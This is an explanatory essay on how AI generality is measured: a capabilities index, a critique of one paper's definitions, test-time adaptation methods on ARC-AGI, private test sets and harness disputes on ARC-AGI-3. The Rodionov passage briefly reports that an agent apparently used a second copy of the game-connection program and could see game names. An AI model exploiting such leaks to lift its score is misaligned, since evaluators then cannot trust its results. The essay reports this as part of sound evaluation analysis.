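Even so, a single number can be useful for comparing models. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adapts *item response theory*, a method from psychology that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In the index, benchmarks take the place of questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

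$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method looks for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, both with $\alpha=1$. A model with a capability of 2 should score 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 4 should score 95% and 50%. If developers test a new model only on the hard benchmark and it scores 50%, the formula gives it a capability of 4 and a predicted score of 95% on the easy one.

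The main argument for such an index is that it can compare models from different years, even when they have been tested on few of the same benchmarks. The overlap is often small because benchmarks become too easy after a year or two and developers stop reporting them. The comparison works if enough models in between have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new. Defenders of the index can treat $C$ as a summary that predicts results, and judge it by its predictions, without claiming that it is a real mental ability.

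The same models tend to do best on very different tests, so scores on some tests help predict scores on others. In the table that Fourati reproduces, Gemini 3 Pro had the best result of the four models on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13. Someone who had seen half of these results could have guessed most of the rest. But they would also have guessed, wrongly, that GPT-5.1 was better than Claude at finding things on a screen, where it scored less than a tenth as much.

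The formula has no place for such an exception, since every model gets a single $C$. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, a system's generality depends on how steeply its own curve falls, whereas in item response theory the steepness belongs to the test. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else may therefore receive the same $C$ as one that is fairly good at everything. The difference appears only in the errors, the gaps between predicted and actual scores. An index of this kind measures progress on the assumption that one number describes each model reasonably well. A rise in the index is good evidence that models are improving on the sort of task that people have turned into benchmarks, but not that any model is becoming more general.

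### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence at all. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** developers should aim for systems that do well on many tasks.
- **Stability:** there is a fixed set of tasks whose results indicate intelligence.
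- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains success on those tasks.

They argue that evaluation needs a concept of generality but not one of intelligence. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and any fixed set of tasks goes out of date. An evaluator can observe generality by measuring how many tasks a model performs, and how reliably, without deciding whether anything called intelligence is responsible.

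As part of their case, they compare language models' results on ARC-AGI puzzles with their ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and with results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. A model that does better on the puzzles does not always do better on the other measures, so puzzle scores are an imperfect guide to them. The paper presents the comparison in charts and does not state how strong the correlation is. LMArena is not a clear standard of usefulness either, because people can prefer an answer for being friendly or well laid out.

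To show that generality does not depend on the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues describe three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports, and it succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails because no such quantity can capture the sports' conflicting demands.

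The example does not prove much. The first engineer also works from a fixed list, with one more sport on it. The paper only asserts that the third engineer fails, and this conflicts with its own definition of realism, which requires only some list of numbers from which a robot's performance in each sport can be worked out. The robot's three scores are such a list, so realism in this sense is true of every robot, and the engineer cannot fail by assuming it. A serious version of realism would have to claim that a few numbers are enough to predict performance on a great many tasks, which factor studies can test.

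### Two definitions of generality in one paper

The paper's definition of generality is also inconsistent. Dhar and colleagues first define it as a model's average performance over all the tasks in some environment. Two pages later they argue, correctly, that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on completely different tasks. They then adopt the idea of spread over difficulty from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but change the formula to

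$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves. Generality is still $1/S$. The new formula measures how far a model's successes lie from their own average, whereas the original measured whether it had skipped anything easier.

This change makes the measure misleading. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above has infinite generality under the original formula but 0.31 under the new one. If it improves until it solves everything up to difficulty 10, its score under the new formula falls to 0.11. A model that solves only tasks with difficulties between 5 and 6 gets 3.46, by far the highest of the three scores, although it is the narrowest model. The original formula is the better choice for anyone who wants to follow the paper's advice.

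Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to test models on many tasks. They claim that testing on $n$ tasks, with $m$ examples of each, reduces the error in estimating a model's overall performance to about $1/\sqrt{nm}$. Their own proof contains a different result. Leaving out constants, it limits the error to the sum of two parts:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first part is the uncertainty about performance on the tasks in the test, and the second is the uncertainty about all other tasks. With 25 tasks and 100 examples of each, the sum is $0.1+0.2=0.3$, while the claimed result is 0.02. Collecting more examples of the same 25 tasks can't eliminate the second part, because even knowing the performance on those tasks exactly would leave some uncertainty about the others.

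Even with this correction, more tasks still give a better estimate, and the case for variety is stronger. In the example, going from 25 tasks to 100 would halve the larger part of the error, while extra examples of the same 25 tasks would leave it unchanged. But adding tasks reduces the error this way only if the evaluator draws them at random from all the tasks that matter. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers then train on similar ones.

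Dhar and colleagues are right that an evaluator can measure breadth without a theory of intelligence. The ten scores for GPT-5, for example, are informative even to someone who doubts that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory applies to machines. Some version of realism is harder to avoid when predicting how a model will do on an untested task, because the prediction needs a reason to think that the new task has something in common with the old ones. That reason could be a hidden ability or, as in Thomson's explanation, overlapping skills. If one general ability were responsible, a strong model should do fairly well on almost any new task, but if overlapping skills were responsible, it should do well only where the new task uses skills it already has.

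## Methods that adapt at test time

Some systems acquire part of the skill they need after they receive a task. They may reason for longer, write and test a program, or update their own weights. How strongly this supports a claim of generality depends on how much of the work the system does itself and how much its developers did beforehand.

The ARC-AGI puzzles help to separate what a system learns by itself from what its developers built in. Each puzzle has a different rule, so developers can't write the rule of a hidden puzzle into a system in advance. But they know that every puzzle will consist of small coloured grids, so they can supply operations such as mirroring and recolouring, choose a network that suits grids, or generate thousands of practice puzzles. If the system then works out a rule that is new to it, it has learned that rule itself, even though its developers prepared it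 to work with grids.

### Five methods on one puzzle

In the puzzle below, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red. The first two pairs of grids are demonstrations, and the system has to supply the last grid.

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\2&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\2&2&0\end{pmatrix}\to\;?$$

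The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and turn red into blue. The first pair also fits a half turn followed by recolouring, but the second pair rules that out because a half turn would move the shape to the bottom.

*Longer reasoning* needs only a language model. The model writes a guess, perhaps the half turn, checks it against the second pair, finds that it fails and writes another. Its weights stay the same, so everything it learns about the puzzle is in the text it has written. More text is not always necessary. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

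In *repeated sampling with selection*, the model answers the puzzle many times with some randomness, and the system picks which answers to submit. Researchers measure the potential of this method with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If they draw $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

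The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@50 is 97%. But ARC-AGI accepts only two attempts, and pass@2 is 10%. To get near 97%, the system needs a checker that can recognise a correct answer among 50. OpenAI's programming system o1-ioi had the same difficulty when it wrote good programs but failed to submit them. Submitting the most common answers helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

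*Program search* looks for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output. Suppose the developers supply five operations: mirror left to right, mirror top to bottom, quarter turn, shift right, and red to blue. No single operation fits both pairs, but two of the 25 two-step programs do. One mirrors and then recolours, and the other does the same steps in reverse order. The system runs either of them on the third input. It can use the demonstrations to check programs because a wrong program will usually fail on at least one of them. But the number of possible programs grows quickly, and 100 operations give 100 million four-step programs. Developers therefore add rules about what to try first or let a language model write the programs.

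*Test-time training* changes the model's weights. The system hides the output of the second pair and trains the model to predict it using the first pair as an example, then swaps the pairs and repeats the exercise. Two exercises are very few, so the system makes altered copies of the puzzle, for instance by turning every grid a quarter turn or replacing red with green. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of the puzzle and 16 exercises, and swapping colours gives many more. After training on these, the model predicts the missing grid in each version. The system reverses the alterations in the predictions and submits the most common answers. It restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

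A *refinement loop* repeatedly improves an attempt using feedback. If a language model proposes the half turn and recolouring, the system runs that program on both demonstrations and reports that the second output has the shape in the wrong place. The model revises the program, and the loop continues until both outputs are right. Chollet and colleagues describe two such systems. Jeremy Berman's refines instructions in English, and Eric Pang's refines Python programs and builds a library of useful parts. They also count test-time training as a refinement loop that refines weights instead of a program, so the methods overlap.

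### Results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of puzzles. It uses the *private* set for its Kaggle contest, where entries have a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles (about 42 cents each), according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. It tests commercial models on the *semi-private* set, because it has to send the puzzles to the providers' servers. Developers who test their own systems use the *public* puzzles.

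| System | Main method | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle winner (2020) | Hand-made program search | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 20% | Within contest limits | Kaggle contest |
| ARChitects (2024) | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | Within contest limits | ARC Prize contest |
| OpenAI's o3 preview (2024) | Longer reasoning and repeated sampling | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 88% | $4,500 (estimate) | ARC Prize |
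| NVARC (2025) | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 | ARC Prize contest |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Refinement loop | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | About $30 | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | Longer reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 | ARC Prize |

The 2020 winner combined grid operations that a person had written by hand. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, dates the breakthrough to 2024, when test-time training more than doubled the 2020 winner's score. A team called the ARChitects had the best open-source entry that year, though another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% with a similar method. A year later, NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, built on the ARChitects' system. NVIDIA reports that they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights.

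The o3 preview came close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1, but people disputed what the result meant because OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Critics thought this made it a test of prepared skill. Defenders replied that the rules allow practice on those puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues explain that the public training puzzles are there to teach test-takers the core knowledge that the hidden ones require. The practice was fair, but the result doesn't show how o3 would have coped with an unfamiliar format. That would require a score from the same model without the practice, which OpenAI did not publish. The model was also so expensive to run that its third puzzle would have taken it past the $10,000 that ARC Prize now allows for each test run.

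Some much smaller networks start from random weights and never train on ordinary text. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights. It improves a draft answer up to 16 times, revising an internal list of numbers several times before each new draft. Its developer reports that it solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues do not give its cost. CompressARC, with 76,000 weights, trains a new network for each puzzle using only that puzzle. Its developers report that it solves 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

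Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. ARC Prize verified both scores. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle, which ARC Prize had not verified. Within months, Deep Think scored far higher without such a loop, at less than half of Poetiq's cost. In July 2026, ARC Prize's scores for Claude Opus 5 were 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, at slightly higher costs than earlier models with similar scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

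Vahdati and colleagues' survey describes the field in February 2026, and these scores have since made its main finding out of date. They found that every type of approach scored between a third and a half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and interpreted this as a fundamental limit on the ability to combine several rules. Opus 5 lost only 7 points between the two versions. The best entries within Kaggle's budget are still far behind. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% for this year's contest, which is the last to use these puzzles, and the results are due in December.

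### The case that these methods are narrow

A developer who wanted NVARC to sort emails would have to start almost from scratch. Rotating a grid produces another valid grid puzzle, but there is no equivalent for an email, and the practice puzzles would be useless. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry that adapts to each puzzle at test time, but it also relies on assumptions about the puzzles' structure and a special encoding with only 125 tokens. ARC Prize calls the Kaggle systems "purpose-built", and Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they have seen as specific to one domain.

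The small networks also do much worse when the puzzles get harder, even though the format stays the same. The Tiny Recursive Model scores less than a fifth as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. Program search has had similar trouble. SOAR, which trains a language model on its own attempts at writing programs, scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that two people spent about three months extending this approach to ARC-AGI-2 and reached 1.67% on the semi-private set. Learning each rule from its demonstrations did not make these systems good at learning more complicated rules.

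Cost is another objection. Given enough time, a program that tries every possible sequence of operations will solve many puzzles without any intelligence. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a researcher's review of the field, argues that the benchmark would not be interesting without efficiency as an explicit goal. A score achieved at thousands of dollars per puzzle is therefore weaker evidence of efficient learning than the same score at 20 cents per puzzle.

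### The case that generality requires adaptation

No fixed set of skills can cover every task, so a general system has to learn some of what it needs when it is given a new task. A person who solves the mirror puzzle also learns a rule they didn't know a minute earlier, and nobody thinks this makes their intelligence narrow. If learning during the test didn't count, a benchmark could measure only what a system already knew.

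CompressARC is the clearest example because its network is trained only on the puzzle it is solving. Any information it has about the puzzle's rule must come from that puzzle's grids or from the network's design. The developers designed the network to favour grids, but they can't have supplied the rule.

The basic procedures also apply to more tasks than the systems that use them. Any task with a few solved examples allows some form of test-time training, and any task with a checker allows a refinement loop. Chollet and colleagues point to DSPy and GEPA, two tools that refine a system's prompts and other text components to improve its score on any measure the user supplies. They expect general refinement methods to become part of commercial models, but they expect the best results on particular tasks to still depend on specialised knowledge and checkers.

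A model may do the engineering itself. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model wrote new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and plan. In one maze, it started with tools for navigation, then added tools for combat and moving guards as it encountered them. If a person had written these programs in advance, the system would have been more task-specific, but Astra wrote them after encountering each game, so they are evidence of a skill it could use elsewhere.

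In October 2024, ARC Prize's founders, Knoop and Chollet (2024), argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough and that systems would also have to search for programs. Whether later results support them depends on what counts as a program. Chollet and colleagues now suggest that a model's written reasoning is a program in natural language. Under that definition, the prediction came true, but it is hard to say what result would have refuted it.

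Test-time training is a general method, and NVARC is a task-specific pipeline that uses it, so the two cases are compatible. NVARC's score shows that the method can learn new grid rules cheaply after extensive preparation for grid tasks.

### AlexNot

The two cases are harder to apply to AlexNot, a 2026 puzzle solver with no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle, counting both the program's errors and its length. In the mirror puzzle, a program could fit the demonstrations by listing all 18 cells of their outputs, but it would have no answer for the third grid. "Mirror, then recolour" fits equally well and is much shorter. AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, and pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search towards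 likely candidates.

AlexNot's developers report that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. They compare this score with the third-best in the 2025 contest, 12.64%, but the contest used private puzzles, whereas anyone writing pattern-matchers can look at the public ones. AlexNot and NVARC together achieved a stronger result, 31.53% on the hidden puzzles of the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC scored 24% in 2025, so AlexNot seems to solve some puzzles that NVARC can't.

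Case and Danger also built a version called AlexNot-ODE, which they report can rediscover known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a small amount of noisy data. Grids and equations have little in common, so this is better evidence of a general method than another puzzle score would be. But a pattern-matcher for coloured shapes doesn't help with population growth, so people had to supply the building blocks of equations instead. As with the General Problem Solver of 1959, the principles carry over to a new field, but only after people prepare it by hand.

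AlexNot still learns, since neither Case nor Danger knew the rules of the hidden puzzles. A solver can be both task-specific and good at learning within its task. AlexNot is cheap to run partly because of the knowledge in its pattern-matchers, so Chollet's measure would count that knowledge against it as priors.

### When training makes adaptation unnecessary

A model may solve the mirror puzzle without working out the rule. Suppose a developer writes 100 grid operations and generates 100 puzzles for each ordered pair. The resulting million puzzles cover every two-step rule these operations allow. A model trained on all of them can recognise "mirror, then recolour" as a familiar rule. In Chollet's terms, this is only local generalisation, even though the exact grids are new.

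Small specialised networks trained on ARC puzzles have reportedly scored well on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the public puzzles, including the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. The whole ARC-AGI-1 run cost 67 cents. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-weight network trained only on ARC data. The company reports about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, after a little over four hours on one processor, and about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize has not verified either developer's scores. The results show that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 requires no broad ability, but not that practice alone is enough, because both networks also learn during the test run. Vakde thinks every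 concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

The best-known evidence that large models are familiar with ARC data is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's colour numbering unprompted. ARC Prize (2025) believes that this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but is not sure how much. The numbering is weak evidence of how much it helps, because thousands of people have discussed the puzzles online since 2019, and a model could learn the colours from those discussions without having practised many rules.

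Testing a model on a related kind of puzzle is more informative. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 had improved greatly over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but much less on Witness. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

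Researchers with access to two models could test for this by training both on the same large set of practice puzzles before comparing them. If one model's lead came mainly from earlier practice, it should shrink after this training, whereas a lead that came from better learning should remain or grow.

### What private test sets can detect

A hidden test set prevents a system from memorising the answers, but only while the puzzles stay hidden. ARC Prize requires providers of commercial models to agree not to keep the semi-private puzzles, and acknowledges that some could still leak over time. It also compares public and semi-private scores. When outside developers submit a system for verification, it accepts a new score only if the two are close enough:

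| Version | Relative difficulty | Largest accepted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public puzzles are easier | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Closely matched | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public games are harder | 15 percentage points |

A system that solved 60% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 45% of the semi-private ones would fail this check, probably because its developers had fitted it to puzzles they could see. The 3-point limit is strict for sets of this size. If each set were a random sample of 120 puzzles from one pool, a system that solves half of all such puzzles would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance alone, though matching the sets' difficulty should reduce this.

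ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Public puzzles are the easiest to train on, so if semi-private scores start to catch up, models may have been exposed to the semi-private puzzles too.

Neither check can detect dense training on similar puzzles. Training on a million artificial grid puzzles would raise public and semi-private scores together and leave the gap between them unchanged. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that models can now overfit a benchmark even when its test set is private, if the hidden puzzles are too similar to the public ones. ARC Prize's rules for its main leaderboard offer some protection because they favour commercial models with revenue above $10 million a month, whose developers have to satisfy customers with many other needs. But these companies can also use a high benchmark score in their marketing.

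Changing the format is a better check. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder as well as different, so lack of practice can't explain the whole drop. OpenAI also got a much higher score from the same model by changing two settings that affect what it retains between moves.

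## The software around the model: when a harness makes a result narrow

When OpenAI changed those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled, although the model's weights stayed the same. The settings belong to the harness, the software around the model. A harness can raise a score by removing an obstacle, such as a limit on what the model remembers, or by supplying part of the solution. If it supplies part of the solution, the result is narrower than it appears.

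### What the parts of a harness do

A language model keeps no memory between requests. On every turn of a game, the harness has to send the model a text with all the information it needs, read the reply and pass an action to the game.

*Context handling* determines what that text contains. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's official harness for ARC-AGI-3 sent the model its past moves and short notes but discarded its private reasoning after each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each game frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for about 42 frames. If a model discovered on its tenth move what a switch does, the harness could have dropped the evidence by the sixtieth move.

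A *memory* keeps information outside that text. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that adds every board to a log file, which the model can search for earlier positions.

*Tools* do work that the model would otherwise have to do by reasoning. A model that can run Python can write its own copy of a game and try thousands of moves in it without those moves counting against its ARC-AGI-3 score. But tools can also hurt performance. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest, found that its model played worse with hand-made tools.

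*Control logic* is ordinary program code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its replies. In Reki, the runner-up for the same prize, fixed rules steer exploratory clicks towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules encode the developer's knowledge of ARC-AGI-3 and help only in games that have buttons, whereas Python is useful for almost any task.

### Harnesses built for the benchmark

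Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on all 25, most of which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. The Decoder described the 97.1% as a result on a known environment. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games a harness's developers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

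However, TR87 is not one of the three games the paper lists as targets. If the Duke researchers had not seen it, their harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists the Duke team's agent at 50.2% on the public set. Full marks on the three target games would contribute 12 points, so if this is the same version of the harness, at least 38 points came from other games. The harness apparently transferred within ARC-AGI-3, though unevenly. The test also showed that Opus 4.6 could read the boards and use the controls well enough to win a game that, according to ARC Prize, only six of twelve people finished.

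The foundation itself released a harness that is a much clearer example of narrowness. It replays recorded human moves and scores 95.3% on the public games, but it would be useless in a game that nobody had solved.

Other harnesses do not replay anyone's moves. Their scores on the public games, which ARC Prize has not verified, vary widely, but three of them are above 95.3%:

| Harness | Date (2026) | Score on public games | Cost | How it works |
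|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolica | March | 36.1% | $1,005 | Agent software around Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenClaw, adapted by ARC Prize | May | 5.2% | $2,912 | General agent software with memory and code execution |
| baseline1 | July | 99.0% | $400 | The model writes a simulation of the game and plans in it |
| Retrodict | July | 99.9% | $654 | The model must test its ideas about the rules against past frames |
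| Tycho | July | 100% | $2,986 | The model can ask a helper to build a simulation of the game |

The table can't show which of these ideas works best, because the systems also differ in model, prompts and memory. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the systems' overall results therefore do not isolate the effect of any one part.

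*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version of baseline1, which was developed by Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET. He gave a coding agent a controller, a format for its simulations, programs that check them against past observations, and another program to carry out plans. He included no rules for particular games. The harness contains his knowledge of the format, but the model has to work out each game. He also found that earlier versions had leaked information. The agent could see the games' public names, and it apparently used a second copy of the program that connects to the game.

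Developers often compare such results with official scores on the semi-private games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares its score with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, and Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In both cases the two scores come from different games, so the gap does not measure the effect of the harness. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games materially easier, while its *Official Testing Policy* calls them harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better than the policy.

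### The dispute over discarded reasoning

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it banned custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation wanted to exclude preparation for particular public games and for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, since either could raise the score without improving the model at anything else. It argued that people solve the games without a briefing or outside tools, and that a generally intelligent system should too. It also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into the models eventually, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning.

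On LessWrong, momom2 objected that this was like forbidding step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. momom2 guessed that the benchmark would become trivial once developers trained a model to start every task by building its own harness.

Every test needs a harness, because some program has to choose what to send to the model. OpenAI objected to what ARC Prize's program left out and changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

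OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with their past reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again on every move. This is a good argument, since ARC Prize's human testers did not forget their plans after each key press. But the official prompt also included a statement that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could have written its plans there. Because knowing what to write down is a useful general skill, the low score reflected a weakness of the model as well as the harness.

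Chollet responded by distinguishing two kinds of set-up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He ruled out harnesses that someone made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Chollet acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and costs. (The article's headline repeats OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5, but OpenAI's 38.3% is a public score and Opus 5's 30.2% is a semi-private one.)

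### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
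|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons before each move when it uses the Standard harness, but hardly at all when it uses the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning and the Adapter than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the differences of a point or two between the Adapter scores probably mean little.

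Oddly, Astra did twice as well with the Standard harness when reasoning was off as when it was set to low effort. This may be because, with reasoning off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it uses private reasoning, which is lost. With reasoning off, the Adapter should also have little private reasoning to retain, so its 61-point advantage at that setting would come mostly from how it handles long conversations. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

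Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times as high.

ARC Prize now plans to report both harnesses on its leaderboard and label them clearly. This is sensible because the two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard score compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and it partly reflects how well each model takes notes. The Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. By Chollet's standard, the harness doesn't make the Adapter score narrow, since retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games and any developer can use them.

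### One agent on three benchmarks

It is easier to judge whether a harness is general when it has been used on more than one benchmark. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran an agent with the same code, prompts and tools on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 labyrinths from a collection called AGI Maze, and the 89 practical computing tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent consists of Codex, a workspace where it can write and run programs, and a small controller that prompts it to continue if it stops early.

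Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of continuing until it had finished, the agent now had to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure. Nobody reads the report, and the controller just reminds the agent of its goal, suggests rereading the task description if necessary, and tells it to continue.

The instruction raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score for both models at every effort level Rodionov tested, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. It also raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use AGI Maze results to select it, so the improvement on the mazes is evidence of transfer, at least between puzzle-like games.

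Rodionov also compared the general agent with a harness he had built for ARC-AGI-3. That harness sorts observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and restarts the level after a loss. It supplies no extra rules or solutions. To find out how much the restarts matter, he added only that feature to the general agent. The agent's description already included the instruction to reset after a loss, but in the new version a script did the reset instead.

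| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With the new instruction | With scripted resets too | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

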